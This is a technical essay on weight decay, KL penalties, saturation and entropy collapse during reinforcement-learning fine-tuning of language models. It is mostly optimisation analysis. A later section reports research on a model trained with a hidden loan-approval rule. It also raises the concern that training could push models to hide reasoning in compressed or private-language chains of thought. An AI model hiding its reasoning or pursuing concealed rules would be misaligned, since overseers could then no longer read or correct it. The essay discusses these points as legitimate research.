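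All these methods have to choose inputs because computing the size of a network's function over all possible inputs is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko proved this NP-hardness in *Stochastic Weighted Function Norm Regularization* (2017) and estimated the size from samples instead.

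## What happens when the model is almost certain of its next token

The softmax, the last step from weights to outputs, is much less sensitive to changes in the logits when the model is almost certain of a token. If a token's logit rises by 1 while the others stay fixed, a token at 50% goes to 73%, but a token at 99.9% only goes to 99.96%. When one probability is so close to 1 that the softmax hardly responds to the logits, the softmax is saturated. This happens in a lot of ordinary text, because the second half of a word or the next digit of a copied number is rarely in doubt. Saturation reduces some of the pressures that training puts on a policy almost to zero, but not all of them.

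### Four forces on one logit

Consider a choice between two tokens. Let the first have the logit $z$ and the second a logit of 0, so that the first token's probability is

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

Let $p_0$ and $z_0$ be the reference policy's values of $p$ and $z$, and let $g$ be how much more reward the first token earns than the second. The expected reward is $gp$ plus a constant, so its slope in $z$ is $g\,p(1-p)$.

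The derivative of the reverse KL with respect to $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$, which is $z - z_0$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{dz} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = p(1-p)(z-z_0)$$

The part of the forward KL that depends on $z$ is $-p_0\log p - (1-p_0)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative is $-p_0(1-p) + (1-p_0)p$, which simplifies to $p - p_0$. An L2 penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}z^2$ on the logit has the derivative $\lambda z$.

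The table shows the size of each force for a reference at $p_0 = 0.9$ (so $z_0 \approx 2.20$), with $g = 1$, $\beta = 1$ for both KL penalties and $\lambda = 0.001$. The reward pushes $z$ up, and the penalties pull it down.

| Probability $p$ | Reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL | L2 on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.0022 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.024 | 0.09 | 0.0046 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0047 | 0.099 | 0.0069 |
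| 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.100 | 0.012 |

The gradients of the reward and the reverse KL both contain the factor $p(1-p)$, so both vanish as $p$ approaches 1. The forward KL gradient levels off at $1-p_0 = 0.1$, while the L2 gradient keeps growing. By $p = 0.999$, the L2 gradient exceeds the reverse KL gradient, even though the L2 coefficient is a thousand times smaller.

As the policy becomes more certain, the gradients of the reward and the reverse KL shrink at the same rate, so confidence alone never makes the reward outweigh the penalty. A problem arises when the certainty comes from elsewhere, such as updates on other prompts. If those updates push this logit to 11.5, the reverse KL gradient is almost zero and does little to bring it back.

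The forward KL looks better in the table, but the table shows its average force. GRPO's usual implementation, with $K_3$ in the loss, gives the forward-KL gradient only on average over samples from the policy. At $p = 0.999$, a sample of the first token contributes a pull of 0.0001, and a sample of the second contributes 99, so nearly all of the force comes from one sample in a thousand. Most groups won't contain that sample, and in those groups the penalty does next to nothing at this position.

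### Where a 90% certainty ends up

If $p$ starts at $p_0 = 0.9$ and the two tokens earn the same reward, both KL penalties leave it there, because their gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference. With no reward difference to oppose it, the L2 penalty drives the logit $z$ to 0 and $p$ to 0.5. When $z$ has halved, the odds have fallen from 9:1 to 3:1 and $p$ is 0.75.

With a reward gap of $g = 1$, the reverse KL penalty balances the reward at $z = z_0 + g/\beta$. For $\beta = 1$, this gives $z \approx 3.20$, a probability of 0.961. The forward KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ balances the reward when $p(1-p) = p - 0.9$, which gives $p = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$. The L2 penalty with $\lambda = 0.001$ balances the reward when $p(1-p) = 0.001z$, which gives $z \approx 5.24$.

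| Penalty | No reward gap | Reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 0.9 | 0.961 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.999995 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.9 | 0.949 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.991 |
| L2 on the logit, λ = 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| L2 on the logit, λ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.817 |

The L2 results would be the same from any starting probability, because $z_0$ doesn't appear in the balance. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the rewarded token ends up less likely than before training. But a weak L2 penalty preserves some uncertainty. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the second token keeps a probability of about 1 in 190, whereas under a reverse KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ it falls to 1 in 200,000.

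### Groups in which every response earns the same reward

The reward gradient fades more abruptly under GRPO, which learns from differences within a group of responses, because a confident policy produces few differences. If the reward depends only on this one choice, about 43% of groups of eight contain a single kind of answer at $p = 0.9$, rising to 92% at $p = 0.99$ and over 99% at $p = 0.999$.

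Such a group contributes no gradient from the reward because standard implementations set its advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The remaining groups partly make up for this. When seven of eight responses agree, dividing by the small standard deviation enlarges the update. At $p = 0.999$, the division raises the average push on $z$ from 0.001 to 0.0026, but that push comes in rare, large updates.

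*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that when every response in a group is unsafe, the equal rewards also produce zero advantage, so only the KL term acts on that group. The researchers first ran GRPO on 30 prompts and saw no learning, so they enlarged the set to 1,000. They suggest that the first run failed because there was too little contrast within groups, but they didn't report how many groups had zero advantage.

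Decoupled weight decay also continues. If the rewards within each group in a batch were equal and there was no KL penalty, Adam's running average of past gradients would keep moving the weights for a few dozen steps, and then only decay would move them.

Some recipes discard these groups. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* filtered out prompts that the model always or never solved, because they offer no learning signal. A discarded prompt also adds no KL term to the loss. As a result, only weight decay still acts directly on the tasks a model has completely mastered, and the KL penalty protects those tasks only through the prompts that remain in the batch.

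### Right and wrong certainty

Suppose a model puts 99.9% on "4" after "2 + 2 =" and 99.9% on a wrong step in an algebra problem. In the two-token model both logits are 6.9, so an L2 penalty pulls both toward zero equally strongly, reducing the model's confidence whether or not it is justified.

Shrinking the logits can make long answers less reliable, because they depend on many steps that are right and nearly certain. If each token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of 0.9999, the chance of a response with no deviations is 90%. Shrinking every logit by 10% raises the chance of a deviation at each token from 0.01% to 0.025%, and the chance of a response with no deviations falls to 78%. Some deviations are harmless, but in arithmetic or code many are errors.

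A KL penalty reflects whether the certainty is new. If the reference model was uncertain about the algebra step, the penalty pulls the policy back towards uncertainty, though only weakly if it is a reverse KL. If the reference was already certain and wrong, the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the mistake. Only the reward term here depends on correctness, and the policy must sample an alternative before the reward can correct anything.

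In a blog post, Cui calls confident mistakes "silent errors" and conjectures that RLVR misses them because the gradient is often weak at low entropy. He proposes using a stronger model as a teacher to find them, by looking for tokens where the student's entropy is low but its reverse KL from the teacher is high. He compares Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B on the hardest MATH500 problems. Using a better model as the reference would supply the information that weight decay lacks. But the formula above suggests that reverse KL would be better for finding these tokens than for correcting them, since the divergence can be large while its gradient is tiny.

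### From one logit to a network's weights

A logit isn't a weight, and no optimiser decays it directly. To see what changes, let the logit be $z = w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a vector of output weights and $h$ is the vector of activations that the rest of the network computes for this context. Under plain gradient descent, with $h$ held fixed, one step changes the logit by

$$\Delta z = \eta\,\|h\|^2\, g\,p(1-p) \;-\; \eta\lambda z$$

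The decay term has the same form as a penalty on the logit. The reward term is larger by a factor of $\|h\|^2$, because the gradient changes every component of $w$ in the direction that increases expected reward. The two terms balance where $g\,p(1-p) = \frac{\lambda}{\|h\|^2}z$.

In a model with 4,096 activations, normalised so that their squares average 1, $\|h\|^2$ is 4,096. Weight decay of 0.1 acts on the logit like an L2 penalty of about 0.00002. With a reward gap of 1, $p$ settles at 0.9998, whereas a penalty of 0.1 on the logit itself would give 0.817. Adam changes these numbers because it rescales the gradient but not the decay. They only illustrate how much the two penalties can differ.

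The weights in $w$ are also shared across many contexts. Suppose one position has no reward gap, but its activations resemble those of another position where the reward does favour the first token. The gradient from the second position keeps $w$ from decaying to zero, so the model stays confident at the first position too. A logit therefore decays to zero only if nothing else in training maintains the weights that produce it.

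Under some conditions, weight decay acts like a higher sampling temperature. Developers sample at temperature $T$ by dividing every logit by $T$ before the softmax. If the matrix that produces the logits shrinks to a fraction $c$ of its size, every logit shrinks to the same fraction, which has the same effect as sampling at $T = 1/c$. Shrinking this matrix by 10% is equivalent to a temperature of 1.11 and, when there are only two possible tokens, lowers the likelier one's probability from 0.9 to 0.878. The tokens' ranking doesn't change, so a system that always picks the most likely token would produce the same text.

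The equivalence is exact if the activations stay the same and the output layer has no separate bias terms. But many models use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the logits. Shrinking that matrix also weakens the embeddings relative to what later layers add, and this can change which token is most likely. Weight decay in the earlier layers can have the same effect.

Training can also undo a change of temperature by making the logits larger again. A team at NVIDIA sampled at a temperature of 1.2 to encourage variety and found that higher temperatures only delayed the loss of entropy. Unlike a change of temperature, weight decay shrinks the logits again at every step, but the reward gradient can still enlarge them wherever there is a reward gap.

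### The cost of moving a near-certain token

The softmax makes it hard to change a saturated probability, and KL divergence makes such a change expensive when it does happen. Zhang and colleagues, whose GRPO runs on the Countdown puzzle collapsed when they made one update per batch, prove how expensive. If a token has probability $p$ and an update changes it by a small amount $\delta$, then the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is at least about

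$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\,p(1-p)}$$

The proof starts from the approximation $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (\Delta p_i)^2/p_i$ for the KL divergence, which holds for small changes. Raising one token's probability by a given amount produces the least divergence when the other tokens lose probability in proportion to what they have, and substituting these changes into the sum gives the formula. A change of 0.0001 produces a divergence of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ nats at $p = 0.5$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ at $p = 0.999$, which is 250 times as much.

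This is consistent with the table of forces, because a small change $\Delta z$ in the logit moves the probability by only $\delta = p(1-p)\,\Delta z$. Substituting this gives a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}p(1-p)(\Delta z)^2$, which, for a fixed change in the logit, is smallest for saturated tokens. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that confident tokens are dangerous to train on. They are dangerous only if something moves their probabilities despite the weak gradient.

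Zhang and colleagues suggest that Adam does this, because the size of its updates depends little on the size of the gradient. This explanation seems plausible but incomplete, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient after it has been summed over the batch, so a confident token's small contribution stays small next to a larger one from an uncertain token. The mechanism would matter most when the model is almost certain of nearly every token in the batch.

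Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO) filters responses by the average log-probability of their tokens under the current policy. A response with an average above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86, contributes no gradient. LGPO uses no clipping or reference model.

On Countdown with one update per batch, LGPO stayed stable for 800 steps, by which point ordinary GRPO had collapsed. With a KL penalty of 0.001, GRPO's reward still fell to zero around step 900. The researchers think the penalty failed because it restrains the average deviation rather than individual updates on near-certain responses. They tried only that one coefficient in this set-up, and 0.001 is weak. On maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO with one update per batch also degraded late in training, but LGPO did not.

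Further runs on Countdown support the focus on confident responses:

- Discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps.
- Applying the filter only some of the time also led to collapse, and it came sooner the less often the filter applied.
- Filtering out only the confident responses with positive advantages wasn't enough. Training still collapsed.

The last result is surprising because a negative advantage reduces the policy's confidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a response fails, GRPO penalises all its tokens, including those in correct steps the model had already mastered. Of the tokens that LGPO removed, 48.9% had zero advantage and would have contributed nothing, 45.1% had a negative advantage, and 6.1% had a positive one.

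GRPO without the division by the standard deviation stayed stable for 300 steps even without clipping, which suggests that the enlarged updates from groups with nearly uniform rewards are partly responsible for the instability. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* argues that unlikely tokens dominate the updates and hinder learning on the likely ones. The gradient on a sampled token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, so a token with probability 0.01 gets a gradient almost ten times as large as one with probability 0.9. This problem and the one with near-certain tokens could occur in the same run.

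All of Zhang and colleagues' runs used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, and some still collapsed. At their learning rate of one millionth, this decay shrank the weights by only one part in ten million per step. Decay this weak doesn't prevent collapse, but we can't tell from these runs whether stronger decay would.

### How a policy becomes too certain

During reinforcement learning, the model tends to become almost certain of its next token in more and more contexts. The average entropy of the next-token distribution falls quickly, the responses in a group become alike, and learning stalls. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

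*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when a single update lowers entropy. If training raises only the logit of a token with probability $p$, the entropy $H$ falls when $p > e^{-H}$ and rises when $p < e^{-H}$. In the opening three-token example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is 0.83 and the threshold is 0.44. Raising the first token's logit therefore lowers the entropy, and raising either of the other two logits increases it.

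A GRPO update changes all the logits at once, by an amount proportional to the advantage times $1 - p_k$ for the sampled token $k$ and minus $p_i$ for every other token $i$. With $S_i = p_i(H + \log p_i)$, the change in entropy is then

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\Big(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size times the advantage. In the example, rewarding the first token lowers the entropy by $0.14\alpha$, while rewarding either of the others raises it by $0.28\alpha$. The policy samples the first token two thirds of the time, so the effects cancel exactly on average. Wang and colleagues prove that they always do when the samples come from the current policy and the advantage doesn't depend on the token.

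Entropy therefore collapses only if likely tokens tend to be the ones that receive positive advantages. We would expect this in a model that already solves many of its problems, because its usual answer is often right.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *STARE* that the process then reinforces itself. As the distribution narrows, the policy samples fewer of the unlikely tokens that could widen it again, so the next update narrows it further. In their analysis, the narrowing and widening effects nearly balance in long responses, so a slight change in weighting can reverse the direction. Their method gives more weight to unlikely tokens in successful responses whenever entropy falls below a target. It kept 7-billion-parameter models stable for over 5,000 steps, and its average accuracy on two maths competitions was 4% to 8% higher than that of DAPO and other baselines.

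If the balance is that delicate, weight decay's steady pull on the logits might matter more than we would expect from its size. This is speculation, because none of the comparisons here varied the decay.

The most detailed measurements come from Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems. Entropy fell on maths prompts and also on prompts from other subjects, though less. Small details of the algorithm had a large influence on this:

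- Raising the clipping limit on increases in a token's probability from 20% to 28% prevented the collapse and even increased entropy, because it lets unlikely tokens gain ground.
- Letting probabilities fall by 28% instead of 20% made the collapse worse.
- More updates per batch made entropy fall faster. They raised the reward on the training problems but improved average accuracy on new maths problems by less than 1%.
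- Narrower training data lowered entropy further, although a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

Jin and colleagues also removed clipping entirely and found training stable with few updates per batch. Zhang and colleagues did not find this on Countdown. The two teams used different models and tasks, so we can't say which difference explains the conflicting results.

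Lower entropy can accompany better performance, depending on the task. Jin and colleagues computed rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy over the course of training. The correlation was −0.89 on programming problems, where scores tended to rise as entropy fell. It was 0.63 on following instructions and 0.42 on the AIME 2024 competition, with weaker values on the other maths tests. A model can also improve without losing entropy. When Jin and colleagues used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep entropy near its original level, accuracy on AIME 2024 ended up higher than without the bonus.

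Too much entropy can also signal a problem. When Zhang and colleagues made 16 updates per batch, GRPO with clipping finished with an entropy of 2.21 and a reward of 0.66, while LGPO finished with a lower entropy of 0.80 and a higher reward of 0.76.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) looks at just the first token of each response, which depends only on the prompt. This token's entropy fell steadily during training. It was much lower after one epoch on high-reward examples than after one epoch on low-reward examples, which fits the idea that entropy falls because training rewards what the policy already does.

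NVIDIA's researchers found their small KL penalty a stronger and more stable remedy than DAPO's adjustments or a higher temperature. The forces above suggest that the penalty would have to be applied from the start to work best, because it has the most influence on a token that is still moderately uncertain and very little once the token has saturated.

### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that deep image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident. Increasing weight decay improved calibration, even well past the point where it began to reduce accuracy. They also proposed temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data.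 This leaves the classifier's top choice unchanged, as does shrinking the output matrix.

Those were classifiers trained from scratch, and a language model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning has a different problem. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses. After GRPO, both kinds had become more probable and the gap between them had narrowed, so the model's confidence was a weaker indicator of whether it was right.

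(This isn't calibration in the strict sense, because Jin and colleagues didn't compare a stated confidence with a success rate. It measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.)

Temperature can correct the first of these changes but not the second, because it divides every logit by the same number. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its right answers and 60% confident in its wrong ones before training, and 99% and 98% confident afterwards. Dividing the logits by 2.09 brings the right answers back to 90%, but leaves the wrong ones at 87%, well above their original 60%.

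An entropy bonus during training reduced both changes. With coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002, the models were less overconfident than under plain GRPO, and a coefficient of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, made the overconfidence worse. Weight decay might have a similar effect if it acted early enough, but these runs don't test that.

Weight decay may also soften some outputs more than others. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) describes how, when some classes are much rarer than others, increasing weight decay makes a classifier do worse on the rare ones. A language model's classes are tokens, and rare tokens get fewer gradients to offset the decay. A model that looks better calibrated on average could therefore have lost accuracy on rare tokens.

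### Useless reasoning text

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and some of this text seems to contribute nothing. The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of it is left over from earlier in training. GRPO reinforces every token of a successful response, so the model can form a habit of using a phrase because it once appeared alongside good answers, and later training may never discourage it.

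The post includes a small test by Andy Arditi on a model that he and his colleagues had trained to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model followed the rule in 99.5% of cases when it reasoned as usual. When he forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning.

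The post concludes that the model mostly didn't need its reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But if guessing would score 50%, the forced answers kept only about half to two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing, so the reasoning text may have helped somewhat.

This idea, combined with the forces above, leads to a conjecture about weight decay. Suppose the first token begins a useless sentence and the second skips it. If both lead to equally good answers, the reward gap is zero and so is the average reward gradient, at any probability. If skipping the sentence is slightly better, say by 0.01, the force at $p = 0.999$ is still only 0.00001. The habit of writing the sentence persists because little or nothing pushes against it. Weight decay would keep pulling on the logit, so perhaps it could erode the habit.

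When all eight responses are right, neither useful nor useless steps get a reward gradient, and decay weakens both equally. Once decay has weakened a useful step enough to cause errors, some responses fail, rewards within the group differ again, and the gradient strengthens the step. Dropping a useless sentence causes no errors, so the reward gradient doesn't restore it. In the two-token model with $\lambda = 0.001$, the useful step settles at a probability of 0.995, while the useless one drifts to 0.5. Decay and the reward together could thus distinguish useful steps from useless ones, which neither does alone.

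This would protect only the skills that the training prompts exercise, and others would erode along with the useless text. The argument also depends on the useless sentence having its own weights, but in a real network those weights probably help produce useful sentences too. The process would also be slow. If decay on the output matrix were the only force, reducing a two-token probability from 0.999 to 0.9 would take about 11 million steps at the settings Zhang and colleagues used.

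Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* doesn't mention weight decay. One could test it directly by training the same model at several decay strengths and measuring how much of its reasoning can be deleted without changing the answers.

There are also reasons to doubt the premise. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning text grew, peaked and then shrank during training, so at least some surplus text disappears without special treatment. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* lists leftover text as one possible explanation for the unreadable passages in some models' reasoning, alongside unstable training that produces them for no particular reason. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* adds several more explanations, all presented as speculation. For example, odd tokens might be a more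 compact private language, or filler that helps a model break out of a repetitive line of thought. If filler does help, eroding it would reduce accuracy.

Softer distributions might even add nonsense to the model's reasoning. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers trained small reasoning models on maths with different temperatures, KL penalties and length limits. Several set-ups, especially those with high temperatures, produced accurate answers but nonsensical tokens in the reasoning. Training reinforces all the tokens in a successful response, including random ones, and a higher temperature produces more random tokens. Weight decay on the output layer would have a similar effect, though probably a much weaker one.

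Penalising length is more direct, because it creates a reward gap where there was none. A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* expected this to eliminate most useless text. The author agreed that it probably would, but worried that it might also encourage a model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer words. Saturation limits this remedy too, because if a model skips a useless sentence only once in a thousand responses, most groups contain no shorter version to reward. Decay or an entropy bonus could in principle make the shorter version common enough for the length penalty to act on it.

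## What weight decay does to training in practice

At the learning rates developers use for reinforcement learning on language models, weight decay changes the weights too little to make a model noticeably less confident or weaken a useless behaviour.

### How small the decay is

In Zhang and colleagues' runs, with a learning rate $\eta$ of $10^{-6}$ and a decay $\lambda$ of 0.1, AdamW shrank each weight by one part in ten million per step. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, used the same two values at Cerebras. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, describe 0.1 as a kind of default in pretraining, so its use in fine-tuning may be a habit carried over from there.

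Over 1,000 steps the total shrinkage is 0.01%, so a weight of 0.02 would end at 0.019998 if nothing else changed it.

Adam's steps are much larger than the changes from weight decay. Because Adam rescales each gradient, a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, which is $10^{-6}$ here. Decay moves a weight of 0.02 by $2 \times 10^{-9}$, 500 times less. For a weight of 1 the ratio is only 10, because decay is proportional to the weight and Adam's step isn't.

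This ratio is $1/(\lambda\theta)$, which doesn't depend on the learning rate, so a weight of 0.02 has the same ratio of 500 in pretraining. Decay matters in pretraining because it always pulls weights toward zero, while Adam's steps partly cancel, and because pretraining has a higher learning rate and many more steps. The table assumes a constant learning rate and no opposing gradient.

| Kind of run | Learning rate | Decay | Steps | Total shrinkage |
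|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 100,000 | 95% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 20,000 | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning, all weights | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA | $10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% of each factor |

These are round numbers for illustration, except for the learning rate and decay in the third row. The LoRA row assumes a learning rate a hundred times higher, which developers can use because they train only a small correction. Decay would then shrink the correction by about 2%.

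Another way to see the difference is to rewrite AdamW's update. If $u_t$ is Adam's rescaled gradient, then

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is an exponential moving average with a memory of about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, an interpretation that Han and colleagues credit to Wang and Aitchison. In the pretraining row the memory is about 33,000 steps, so by the end the model has largely lost the direct contribution of its earliest updates. In reinforcement learning the memory is 10 million steps, so 99.99% of the pretrained value remains after 1,000 steps.

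If Adam's steps had random signs, each step would add $\eta^2$ to the average squared weight, and decay would remove $2\eta\lambda\theta^2$. The weights would eventually settle where the two balance, at a typical size of $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$. This is 0.039 for the pretraining values of $\eta$ and $\lambda$, and 0.0022 for the reinforcement-learning ones. The reinforcement-learning figure is far below the size of the pretrained weights that fine-tuning starts from, but a run would need millions of steps to get near it.

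In a short run, weight decay moves a weight less than the training steps do, even if the direction of each step is random. Over 1,000 steps of size $10^{-6}$, random steps would move a weight about 32 millionths from its start, while decay would move it 2 millionths.

### When rounding removes it altogether

With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a decay of 0.01, the multiplier is $1 - 10^{-8}$. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about $1 - 6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the multiplier rounds to exactly 1. If the code applies decay as a separate multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic, decay never shrinks the weights. At this learning rate, the same happens for any decay below about 0.03.

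Some code may instead add the decay to the gradient step and subtract the sum from the weight. A weight near 0.02 can only change in jumps of about $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$. The decay term is $2 \times 10^{-10}$, so it would change the rounded result in about one step out of nine, and its average effect would be roughly right.

A decay of 0.1 takes effect in both kinds of code, but it may not show in the finished model. If developers store that model in bfloat16, a weight near 0.02 has to move by 0.00006 before its stored value changes, which would take 30,000 steps of decay alone. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that reinforcement learning often changes only 5% to 20% of a model's weights. This fits with decay being too small to show, because decay large enough to change the stored values would change nearly all the weights.

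### L2 inside Adam would be far stronger

All of this assumes AdamW. If an L2 penalty were added to the loss and trained with Adam instead, the same coefficient could have an effect hundreds of times larger, because Adam would rescale the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient.

In a model with 8 billion weights and a gradient of norm 1, the typical gradient for a single weight is about $10^{-5}$. For a weight of 0.02, an L2 term with coefficient 0.1 would add $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$ to that gradient. This is about 180 times larger than the gradient itself, so it would dominate both of Adam's running averages. Adam would then move the weight towards zero by nearly the full learning rate of $10^{-6}$ at every step, or 5% over 1,000 steps, and the reward would have little influence on that weight.

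A gradient length of 1 is only an example, but the comparison shows why a developer can't reuse one optimiser's L2 coefficient with the other. A report of "weight decay 0.1" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the optimiser.

### What decay does in pretraining

In pretraining, weight decay is strong enough to have measurable effects, and the main ones have little to do with restraining the model. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters for 50,000 steps, and those trained with decay of 0.1 or 0.3 reached a lower final training loss than those trained without it. Even without decay, the models did about as well on new text as on training text, so there was no overfitting for decay to prevent.

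They attribute the improvement to the effective learning rate. Many parts of a network depend mainly on the direction of their weight vector, and a step of fixed length turns a short vector further than a long one. If the vector's length is $\|\theta\|$, the effective learning rate under an optimiser like Adam is roughly

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} \propto \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|}$$

Halving the length of the weight vector has about the same effect on its direction as doubling the learning rate. Weight decay limits the growth of the weights during pretraining, which would otherwise lower the effective learning rate. The higher effective rate makes the loss noisier early on but speeds up progress, and the benefit appears when the learning rate is lowered near the end of the run.

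To test this, they trained a model with no decay and raised its learning rate over time to copy the effective learning rate of the decayed runs. In 32-bit precision, its whole loss curve matched theirs. So for this model, a different learning-rate schedule could reproduce the full effect of decay on the loss.

The matched runs in bfloat16 diverged partway through. In a separate set of runs with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, training without decay diverged for all three random seeds in bfloat16 but was stable in 32-bit precision. Adding decay made bfloat16 training stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also stabilised it but slowed training.

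In their abstract, D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", which they soften to "seldom" in the conclusion. Their language models were small, and other work on pretraining gives a more mixed picture of when decay helps:

- *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared decay of 0.5 and 0.1. Most runs did better with 0.5, except at the longest training length of 16.8 billion tokens, where 0.1 was best. No decay at all was worse for most optimisers.
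- *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no benefit for ordinary language models with a billion parameters that saw 96 billion tokens once. When similar models saw one billion tokens 96 times, removing decay severely worsened their loss on new text.
- *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that decay helps only if the learning rate falls during training, which agrees with the account of the effective learning rate.

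Both mechanisms that D'Angelo and colleagues describe have little effect in reinforcement learning. If decay shrinks the weights by 0.01%, the effective learning rate rises by 0.01%. There is also little weight growth to restrain, because 1,000 random steps of $10^{-6}$ would increase the typical size of weights around 0.02 by about one part in a million.

The result on repeated data has limited relevance here. Reinforcement learning often goes over the same prompts several times, but the model writes new responses each time, so it doesn't train on the same text again. Those pretraining runs also used a decay strong enough to affect training.

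Chen and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of weight decay with a cautious variant that leaves the original loss as the training objective. It decays only weights already moving towards zero. Once the loss can't fall further, it searches among equally good sets of weights. It improved results in models with millions to billions of parameters, without adding a hyperparameter to tune.

The paper's abstract covers language-model pretraining and image classification, but not reinforcement learning. If Adam's steps were equally likely to move a weight toward zero or away from it, the cautious rule would decay about half the weights at each step, which would reduce the 0.01% to about 0.005%.

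### Decay before fine-tuning begins

Weight decay can influence fine-tuning even when a developer applies it only during pretraining. Han and colleagues varied the decay in pretraining and then measured how well the models learned new tasks, an ability they call plasticity.

They pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters at weight decay strengths from 0 to 10, with fewer settings for the larger models. Most models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and one group trained on 140. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on each model, using tasks that included maths, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense and safety.

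For step-by-step reasoning tasks, the best pretraining weight decay was 1.0 in all four groups at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 in the group at 140, both above the usual 0.1. In most groups, the weight decay that worked best for later fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

The clearest case is the longer-trained model, whose pretraining loss rose from 2.609 with weight decay of 0.1 to 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning, however, the versions with 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better than the version with 0.1.

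Before fine-tuning, that model's average accuracy on five general tests was 61% with a decay of 0.1 and 60% with 0.3, but only 56% with 1.0, the highest setting. Han and colleagues conclude that decay does not seem to affect this accuracy, which is fair for 0.3 but hard to accept for 1.0. They also found that the more adaptable models sometimes lost more of their earlier ability during fine-tuning.

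Han and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gain in plasticity. With more decay, a simple classifier could predict the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the model's activations. The product of the query and key matrices also acted in fewer directions, about half as many at a decay of 1.0, and the gap between training loss and loss on new text shrank. These changes accompanied better fine-tuning, but Han and colleagues note that they haven't shown that any of them caused it.

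We can't infer from these results what decay does during reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning was supervised, and Han and colleagues warn that results may differ for other kinds of later training. The size of the decay was also very different from that in reinforcement learning. At their published settings, over the shorter pretraining run of the OLMo-2 model, a decay of 0.1 would shrink a weight by about 27% if no gradient updates offset it, and a decay of 1.0 would shrink it by about 96%.

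To shrink the weights by 27% in 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the weight decay coefficient would have to be about 310. For a weight of 0.02, the decay step would then be six times the size of a typical Adam step, and the model would probably lose its existing abilities before it learned anything.

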